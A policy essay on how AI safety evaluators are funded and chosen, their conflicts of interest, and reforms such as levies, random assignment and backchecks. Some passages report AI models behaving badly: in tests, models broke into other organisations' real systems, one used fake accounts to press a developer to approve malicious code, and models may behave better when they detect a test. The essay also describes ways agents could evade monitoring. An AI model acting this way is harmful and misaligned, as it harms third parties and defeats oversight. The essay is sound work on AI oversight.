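Most data protection auditors depend on fees from the organisations they check, but some of the best-known AI evaluators don't. These evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or they review a developer's written argument that its models are safe. Both kinds of work require access that only the developer can give, so even an evaluator that charges nothing risks losing that access if it annoys the developer.

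### Who pays the evaluators?

METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* says it also can't take donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. But developers give it many free tokens, the units of text used to meter model use. METR could probably afford to buy a good share of these, since its *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

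Donations can create indirect conflicts of interest. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, the main backers of those two organisations, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. The ban on METR's donation page covers AI companies' employees but does not mention their investors. An investor might want a favourable report or early warning of a disaster. METR has many other donors, and it promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

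Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The company says it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and raised money from venture investors. Apollo Research (2026) attributed the change to "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations. This suggests that developers pay for at least some of the evaluations, though the company did not mention fees in the announcement.

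Apollo is also building products that monitor AI agents, and its first target customers are companies at the frontier of making or using agents. It could end up selling monitoring software to a developer whose models it evaluates. It might lose the sale if its evaluation were harsh, and an evaluation of that developer's safeguards would cover Apollo's own product. Nigeria's DPCOs have the same conflict when they audit clients they advise. As a safeguard, Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The other two directors could outvote that person.

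Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

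Certification firms work for AI developers on ordinary auditee-pays terms. Schellman, which also issues SOC 2 reports, issued Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate.

A newer kind of firm combines audits with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that announced $15 million in funding in July 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents and offers insurance to companies that pass an audit against it. Its customers are mostly businesses that sell or use agents, such as Wrenpay with its payslip assistant. The customer pays for the audit, but the insurer loses money if a lenient audit passes a risky product.

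How much this helps depends on the harm. Suppose a policy covers losses up to $10 million, and a $20,000 test would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The test would save the insurer an expected $50,000 a year, so it is worth running. For a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, even a test that eliminated the risk would save the insurer an expected $100 a year, because the policy pays at most $10 million however great the damage.

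Government institutes don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they test. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and the smaller Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Both have relied on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses it | What access it gets | Who controls publication |
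|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | METR and the developer agree | From one internal report to employee-like access | Varies: Anthropic could veto or redact the October 2026 review, but under its newer terms it can only require redactions |
| Apollo Research | Investors and donors, probably some developers | Apollo and the developer agree | Models, and in one pilot the developer's training and internal use | Apollo reports publicly on the pilot |
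| UK AISI | Taxpayers | AISI, with the developer's consent | Models before release | AISI, within its agreements |
| Certification firms | The auditee | The auditee | Policies, records and staff | The auditee shows the certificate to whomever it likes |
| AIUC | The business seeking insurance | The business | The AI agent and the controls around it | Mostly the business |

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

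Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on goals their developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not independent of Anthropic.

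Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

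METR's reason for agreeing matters to anyone who hopes to rely on the conclusion later. Safeguards that work on one model might also keep a more capable model safe, but a finding that a model can't do much damage becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its risk report. After reading them in the internal version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or regulator who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. METR could warn readers about this but could not show them the examples.

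METR received no fee, but the terms gave Anthropic a lot of control. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on management's account much as PwC did at Facebook. They described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes to the review's wording and methodology but kept its conclusions.

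A veto can influence reviews even if nobody uses it. An evaluator may soften a draft to avoid a veto, and readers can't see earlier drafts or tell whether other reviews went unpublished. Here the published criticism was severe enough to suggest that METR did not hold back much.

The review is one of several cases in which METR disagreed with a developer that pays it nothing. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR published that review alongside an updated one that accounted for the changes Anthropic planned. In October, METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents described several ways an agent could avoid being monitored. A METR employee and a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research had found these in three weeks of testing. They also found that OpenAI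 had not been monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

These cases are good evidence that an unpaid evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and be invited back, but they can't show how a paid evaluator would have behaved. Nobody has had paid and unpaid evaluators review the same models, the way Moody's and Standard & Poor's once rated the same bonds.

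### What changed when evaluators moved in?

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

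The first large result came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

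METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

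METR's October review, under the older and more restrictive terms, had no redactions, while its November assessment had many. Redactions can increase with access because a reviewer who sees internal data could reveal many more secrets than one who sees a single report. Deeper access makes an evaluator better informed, but readers can check less of its reasoning and must take more on trust.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also included a less welcome finding about Anthropic's safety commitments. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

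An evaluator can cause harm through a mistake, whoever pays it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August its staff found a fourth while preparing for an outside review by METR, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside evaluation partner had built all four tests. In these tests, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

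### How much work can the evaluators do?

METR's website names 27 technical staff and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Putting six people inside each of these four developers would take 24 of the 27 technical staff, leaving three for all its other research.

Apollo Research reports that its pilot with OpenAI used six evaluators over four months, or two person-years of work for one developer. The pilot covered training, evaluations and internal use of the models.

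Money alone may not solve the shortage. METR's founder, Beth Barnes (posting as elizabethbarnes), wrote that METR has to compete directly with the leading developers for staff. The developers can usually pay far more. Evaluators might also want to work for a developer later, and so hesitate to offend one. Financial auditors face this temptation too, but they have many more potential employers.

Small evaluators also have to protect valuable secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. The secrecy is sensible, but it means fewer METR colleagues can challenge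 a weak conclusion.

### What does the law require?

The European Union has gone furthest towards expecting outside evaluation of the most capable models. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them for breaches. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta declined.

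Under the code's safety chapter, a developer whose model could pose systemic risks must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as run its own tests. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators in the market.

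The code's criteria for evaluators are expertise, security and willingness to keep secrets. Developers choose the evaluators, so they can meet this commitment by paying evaluators themselves. Under the code, developers should also give some independent researchers free access to models after release, which could help expose mistakes in the earlier evaluations.

The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, to undergo a conformity assessment before they go on sale. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the company does the check itself. A notified body, which is a certification body designated by a government, checks some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The company chooses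 and pays the notified body.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to delay them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. As with GDPR certification, the supporting standards were late.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could say so and still comply. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill requiring yearly third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger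 version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, not compulsory audits. Colorado's 2024 law on discriminatory AI decisions used companies' own impact assessments, and legislators postponed it before it took effect.

The debate in Congress is partly about who may evaluate AI systems. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that leaked in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Mowshowitz calls the draft a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, and says it was stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.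 Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A licence would let the government exclude evaluators that lack expertise or have serious conflicts of interest. Without one, a developer could meet a legal duty by hiring a new evaluator that is friendly to it. But a demanding licence could leave almost nobody to do the work at first, as France found with its Lexing certificate. If the licence is too easy to get, it may prove little about the evaluator, as Nigeria found when it revoked 19 of the licences it had issued. A licensed evaluator could still depend on the developer for income and access.

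Developers have made promises beyond these laws. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge to "partner" with an evaluator lets the developer choose the evaluator and set most of the terms.

### What happened to New York City's hiring audits?

In one existing AI audit market, the law requires audits and the audited party pays for them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

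The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

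An auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it has a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. This rules out the self-review that Nigeria allows. The employer or vendor still chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 373 employers for which they found no report did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace a human decision or weigh heavily in it. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report uses no such tool or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

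*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in the scheme. It reports that the narrow definition led most companies to consider their tools exempt, and that auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors. An auditor who depends on the client for data has trouble doing a good job, even without any wish to please the client.

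The city rarely caught violations. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement department had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, and the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones.

None of these studies measured whether paid auditors skewed their results, so New York's experience is little help in judging how lenient auditors are. The main problem there arose before any audit, when employers decided they didn't need one. A frontier developer would find it harder to claim that a law on frontier models didn't apply to it, because the frontier developers are well known. But it could dispute which models, and which internal uses of them, an evaluator may examine.

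### How does AI evaluation differ from data protection auditing?

An evaluator of frontier models has few possible clients, which makes the conflict worse. By Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez's rule, an auditor with four equal clients should refuse an improper request from one only if the chance of losing the other three exceeds 33 per cent. Losing a client wouldn't cut METR's income, but METR would lose access it can't get elsewhere. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's report from the four-developer pilot, acknowledges that METR's reliance on good relations with the companies shaped the process. The companies received a draft of the report as notice, not for approval.

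The small number of clients has one advantage, since it makes punishing an honest evaluator riskier for a developer. If a developer dropped METR after a harsh review, the press would probably report it, while a company like Wrenpay can change auditors without anyone noticing.

AI tests also go out of date quickly. METR's review of Anthropic's models as of July appeared on 20 October, after METR had already published results for another release, Claude Opus 5.5. An ISO 27001 certificate, by contrast, lasts three years. If developers pay for each evaluation, frequent releases make each client worth more and give evaluators more reason to be agreeable. Evaluators may also have to finish before a launch date that the developer sets, which encourages the same shortcuts as a rushed SOC 2 audit. Frequent testing would reduce the conflict of interest only if a different evaluator tested the next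 model and could expose the previous evaluator's mistakes.

Apollo Research argues that testing only a model's final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as one involving the AI company Hugging Face. To test earlier in development, an evaluator needs to work inside the developer for months, which makes it more dependent on the developer's cooperation.

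The secrecy around that access makes the conflict worse because it lowers the chance that anyone will catch poor work. In Gujarat, an engineering college could repeat the auditor's reading at the same chimney, but nobody can repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model unless the developer lets them in. SOC 2 reports are confidential too, but a bank can at least compare dozens from the same auditor. In AI, developers may have good commercial or security reasons to hide the most informative evidence.

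There is also no settled standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while on METR's staff, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Developers don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

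This mostly makes the conflict worse. A SOC 2 auditor who invents a test result has broken professional rules, but an AI evaluator who chooses an easy test may have broken none. A lenient evaluator and an honest but optimistic one can produce the same report. However, without an accepted badge, there is less demand for cheap certificates of model safety, and evaluators have to explain their reasoning instead of filling in a form.

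Some AI systems may behave better when they recognise a test. Data protection has no close equivalent, since restoring a backup works or fails whether or not anyone is testing it. Anthropic lists awareness of evaluations among the limitations of its risk report. In one test by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

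Evaluators have trouble telling whether good behaviour in a test is genuine, mainly because of limits on what they know, and even an evaluator with no conflict of interest would face this problem. It makes the conflict somewhat worse because a clean result is easier to get and a wrong one is easier to excuse. An evaluator paid by the developer has little reason to spend extra weeks finding out whether the behaviour was genuine.

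The worst harms are also too rare to correct a bad evaluator's reputation. If a badly evaluated model had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the evaluator would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. It could build an excellent record in that time, and if it lost its reputation after a catastrophe, that would be too late to protect anyone. This makes the conflict much worse than in data protection, where breaches are common enough for customers to occasionally learn from them. Smaller incidents, such as the four break-ins during Claude's cybersecurity tests, happen more often and could reveal careless evaluation sooner, if the developer finds and reports them.

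## How should the market for AI evaluators be arranged?

Most proposals for the AI evaluation market borrow from financial auditing, product safety or drug regulation. Only one randomised experiment, the pollution-audit trial in Gujarat, has tested several of their main ideas, and it tested them together.

In the table, "experiment" means the Gujarat trial included the arrangement, "observation" means the support comes from comparisons or cases in existing markets, and "argument" means it comes from reasoning alone. The trial measured smoke and waste water, so even the best-supported recommendations apply to AI only by analogy.

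| Design choice | Recommendation | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Every report states its level of assurance | Argument |
| Government's role | A public body runs the tests that need the most secret information | Observation |
| Advice | Evaluators don't sell advice to developers they test | Argument |
| Payment | Developers pay a compulsory levy into a pool | Observation |
| Assignment | The pool's administrator draws the evaluator by lot | Experiment, as part of a package |
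| Fees | The administrator fixes the fee in advance | Experiment, as part of a package |
| Backchecks | A public body repeats part of a random sample of evaluations | Experiment, as part of a package |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes scope, limits and adverse findings | Observation |
| Liability | Evaluators are liable for carelessness, but not for every wrong result | Argument |
| Entry | New evaluators get narrow, provisional licences | Observation |
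| Timing | Compulsory audits expand as the number of eligible evaluators grows | Observation |

### How deep should an evaluation go?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors examine the whole company and verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. An auditor who tests only the public version of a model may miss an internal version with fewer safeguards, or a poorly guarded server from which a thief could copy the model.

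They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much an auditor could have found. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | The model's answers and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, logs, decision records and staff | Long-running concealment, or problems in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
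| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, and any system or decision | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections | New methods of evasion, or hardware compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They counted METR's early review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

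Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks reading what the company supplied and the other spent six months checking it. Stating the assurance level would help a reader tell the two reports apart. But the level could become a badge, as SOC 2 did, if customers ask only whether a developer "has AAL-2". Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, that could get more work if developers adopted the scheme.

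### Which tests should a government run itself?

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to determine how governments and private firms should divide the work. They begin with how critical an audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. For highly critical audits, they favour a public body or an auditor it appoints. They then consider who has the necessary staff, skills and access, and how many audits there will be.

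US regulators are heavily involved in aviation safety and in cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Private firms do most of the checking of radio devices, because there are far more of these products and each can do less harm. By the same reasoning, public bodies would run the tests that probe an AI model's inner workings for dangerous abilities. Private firms, under public supervision, would check a developer's management, its ordinary computer security and its results on standard benchmarks.

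This division would take hundreds of public staff in a country the size of the United States. Stein and colleagues estimated this by scaling other regulators' staff to the AI industry's revenue, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from aviation's 1,800 audit staff gives 600 to 900, and scaling from the 1,200 for medical devices gives 100 to 200. They call the estimates rough, and revenue is a poor guide to how many tests an industry needs.

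They also did not measure which regimes worked. Aviation counts as a regime with heavy public involvement, but a regulator with wide formal powers can still delegate the checking. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, raises a different objection, that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of US federal agencies. The Federation would have the government oversee private auditors instead of testing models itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit overseer that can pay more than the government does but needs government approval for its standards. Such a body might keep its staff more easily, though politicians could still pressure it through the approvals.

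Someone must also write the tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that developers have much of the expertise but also a reason to write tests their models will pass. They would assign an urgent test to whoever can write it fastest. They would have public bodies write more of the tests where a failure would be especially harmful and both developers and outside evaluators have conflicting incentives.

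### Should evaluators also sell advice?

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. US law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Langenbucher notes that the EU's AI Act forbids notified bodies, the certifiers that governments designate, from doing consulting that might affect their judgement.

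Banning evaluators from consulting for the companies they evaluate would stop them from reviewing their own work and remove one source of future income that they might want to protect. But this recommendation rests only on argument, because the Gujarat trial did not test such a ban and Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron is a single case.

The main objection is that whoever finds a flaw often knows best how to fix it. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, where testers and clients work through problems together. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model will help with a dangerous experiment if a user splits the request between ten accounts. Under the approach Kalkar and colleagues favour, the evaluator would describe the problem, state what evidence would show that the developer had fixed it, and then retest the model. The developer would design the repair itself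 or hire another firm to do it. This keeps most of the benefit of the evaluator's knowledge without giving the evaluator a second fee to protect.

Banning evaluators from selling other products to the developers they test does more harm in a small market. Apollo Research, for example, might have to choose between testing a developer's models and selling it monitoring software. If it sold the software, that developer would have one fewer evaluator available.

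### Who should pay?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spent $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding.

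The evidence that payment matters is observational. Standard & Poor's gave some bonds higher ratings after their issuers began paying for the ratings, and factory auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them. A pool would stop any one developer from directly rewarding a lenient evaluator.

The developers could still act together. If five companies supply all the money and can leave whenever they like, evaluators have reason to keep all five happy. Kalkar and colleagues discuss the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board. This protects the money already paid, but the board still depends on Meta for more. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would have a similar weakness because its industry fees would be optional.

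Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes developers pay a levy into an AI fund. American companies already pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992. Neither evaluators nor developers would help govern the AI fund, and a separate public body would approve its budget. Developers could still lobby legislators for a lower levy, but they would have to do it in public and as a group.

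A government could fund evaluations from ordinary taxes instead, but AI evaluation would then compete with schools and hospitals for money every year. Insurers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural buyers of accurate audits because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. But they think insurance suits the risks of using AI systems better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers also have little reason to pay for tests of catastrophic risks, because policy limits cap their losses. Brundage and colleagues did not choose a payment model, though they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

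### Who should assign the evaluator, and for what fee?

A developer that pays into a pool but still picks its evaluator keeps most of its leverage. All three funding proposals therefore give the choice to someone else, whether the fund, its administrator or a clearinghouse. A lottery among qualified evaluators would reduce the developer's leverage further, because lobbying can't influence a random draw. Random assignment was part of the successful package of reforms in Gujarat.

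Developers could reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they did not choose. A public body could partly address this by vetting every evaluator's security before the draw and by letting a developer object to a particular evaluator for a stated reason. An unlimited right to object would let a developer choose its evaluator by rejecting all the others.

Developers could also obstruct an evaluator they dislike by withholding documents. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator list what it needs before testing and that a neutral arbitrator settle disputes. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that objects to a researcher's data request to propose an alternative. If information is still missing, the evaluator should be able to conclude that there was not enough evidence. Otherwise a developer might do better by hiding a weakness than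 by revealing it.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators after a set period. A term of two or three years seems more sensible than drawing a new evaluator for every model, because a new team needs time to learn how a developer works.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest fees that vary with the amount of work and the complexity of the assessment. The administrator could set a standard price for each assurance level and approve more money if the evaluator finds that the job is larger than expected. The Gujarat package also included a fixed fee. A fixed fee stops evaluators from winning work by offering a price too low to cover the tests.

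But a fixed fee also rewards evaluators for skipping work. If an evaluation pays $1 million and costs $900,000 to do properly, the evaluator makes a profit of $100,000. If it skips a third of the work and cuts its costs by a third, the profit rises to $400,000. So someone has to check that the evaluator did the work it was paid for.

### Why moving the money may change little

An evaluator profits from cutting corners when s + qR > pL, the inequality from the opening section. Suppose an evaluator can save $300,000 by skipping tests (s), and an adverse report would carry a 20 per cent chance (q) of losing $2 million in future business from the developer (R). If the evaluator skips the tests, it has a 2 per cent chance (p) of being discovered and losing its licence and $10 million of future business (L).

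A pool that assigns evaluators by lot reduces qR to zero. Backchecks raise p, the chance that skipped work is discovered. Suppose a public body repeats part of one in five evaluations but, because AI tests are hard to compare, detects skipped work in only one in ten of the repeated evaluations where it occurred. That adds two percentage points to p.

| Arrangement | Gain from cutting corners | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
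|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $700,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Pool assigns and pays | $300,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Developer chooses and pays, with backchecks | $700,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Pool assigns and pays, with backchecks | $300,000 | $400,000 | No |

These figures are invented, and with different ones either reform alone could be enough. If the backchecks detected half of the skipped work instead of a tenth, the expected loss would rise to $1.2 million, and cutting corners would not pay even when the developer chose the evaluator. A pool leaves s unchanged, so a legislature that creates a fund but delays the backchecks may get reports that nobody has paid the evaluator to soften but that contain very little testing.

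Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside a protected reserve in the fund to pay for repeated tests. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto the reserve's use. The body that licenses evaluators would examine some evaluations at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

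The Gujarat trial gives some experimental support for backchecks. But AI evaluations are harder to repeat than chimney readings, because the developer may have replaced the model and two honest evaluators may use different methods. To solve the first problem, the developer can keep a copy of the tested version and the evaluator can keep its records, both for a fixed time.

Differences in method are harder to deal with, but the public body can start with tests that produce a number. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks, and the public body's team gets it to complete 38 of the same tasks. The evaluator may have been dishonest, rushed or less skilled at getting the model to perform. One such gap is a reason to ask questions. If the same evaluator reports low numbers for every developer, the administrator should stop giving it this kind of work, whatever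 the explanation.

### What should the evaluator publish?

Langenbucher proposes two layers of disclosure. The public would see which standards and methods evaluators use in general, and a short certificate or score for each company. People would then know what the evaluator tested for, but not how a particular company met the requirements.

A score works best when people agree on what it measures. Readers could learn as little from a frontier model's score as they do from an ISO certificate. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the developer and the licensing body, and publish a structured statement of the result and its limits.

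Both developers and evaluators have reasons to want secrecy. A developer could train its next model on published test questions, and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. Langenbucher accepts that publishing methods could also deprive evaluators of a commercial advantage and lock in immature methods, but considers these risks acceptable because opaque certificates would be worse.

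Most adverse findings can be published without such details. An evaluator can report that a developer failed to monitor one kind of training, or withheld the logs needed to check a claim, without publishing any logs. An outside arbitrator should decide disputed redactions, because a developer has an interest in calling embarrassing facts confidential.

The evaluator should also write the public summary. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish its own if the auditor attests that it is fair. Facebook's account of Protiviti's assessment is a reason to be stricter. The account was favourable even though the assessment found many problems, and an auditor might still have approved it as fair.

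The evaluator needs to be able to speak to someone in the company other than the managers whose work it criticises. Langenbucher suggests a committee modelled on the audit committee, in which independent directors hear from the auditor directly. The members of an AI committee would also have to help engineers and lawyers understand each other, since the two groups may mean different things by a word like "fairness".

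### Should a careless evaluator have to pay damages?

Under strict liability, an evaluator would pay for harm from a model it had approved even if it had done everything properly. Some scholars have proposed versions of this for gatekeepers in financial markets, but Langenbucher argues that it would suit AI badly. The standards are unsettled, the evaluator usually sees only part of the system, and court decisions are hard to predict. Cautious evaluators might demand precautions that cost more than they are worth.

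Strict liability would drive careful evaluators away without compensating many victims. Suppose a careful evaluator still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a model that later causes $1 billion of harm. Its expected liability would be $1 million per evaluation, which could equal its entire fee. If the harm did occur, a small evaluator would go bankrupt long before paying $1 billion.

Liability for carelessness is easier to justify, but courts need to know what a careful evaluator would have done. Langenbucher describes the case of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that had assessed PIP under EU rules. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the rules imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine implants or read PIP's business records, and it left compensation to national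 law. Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had met its obligations, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct.

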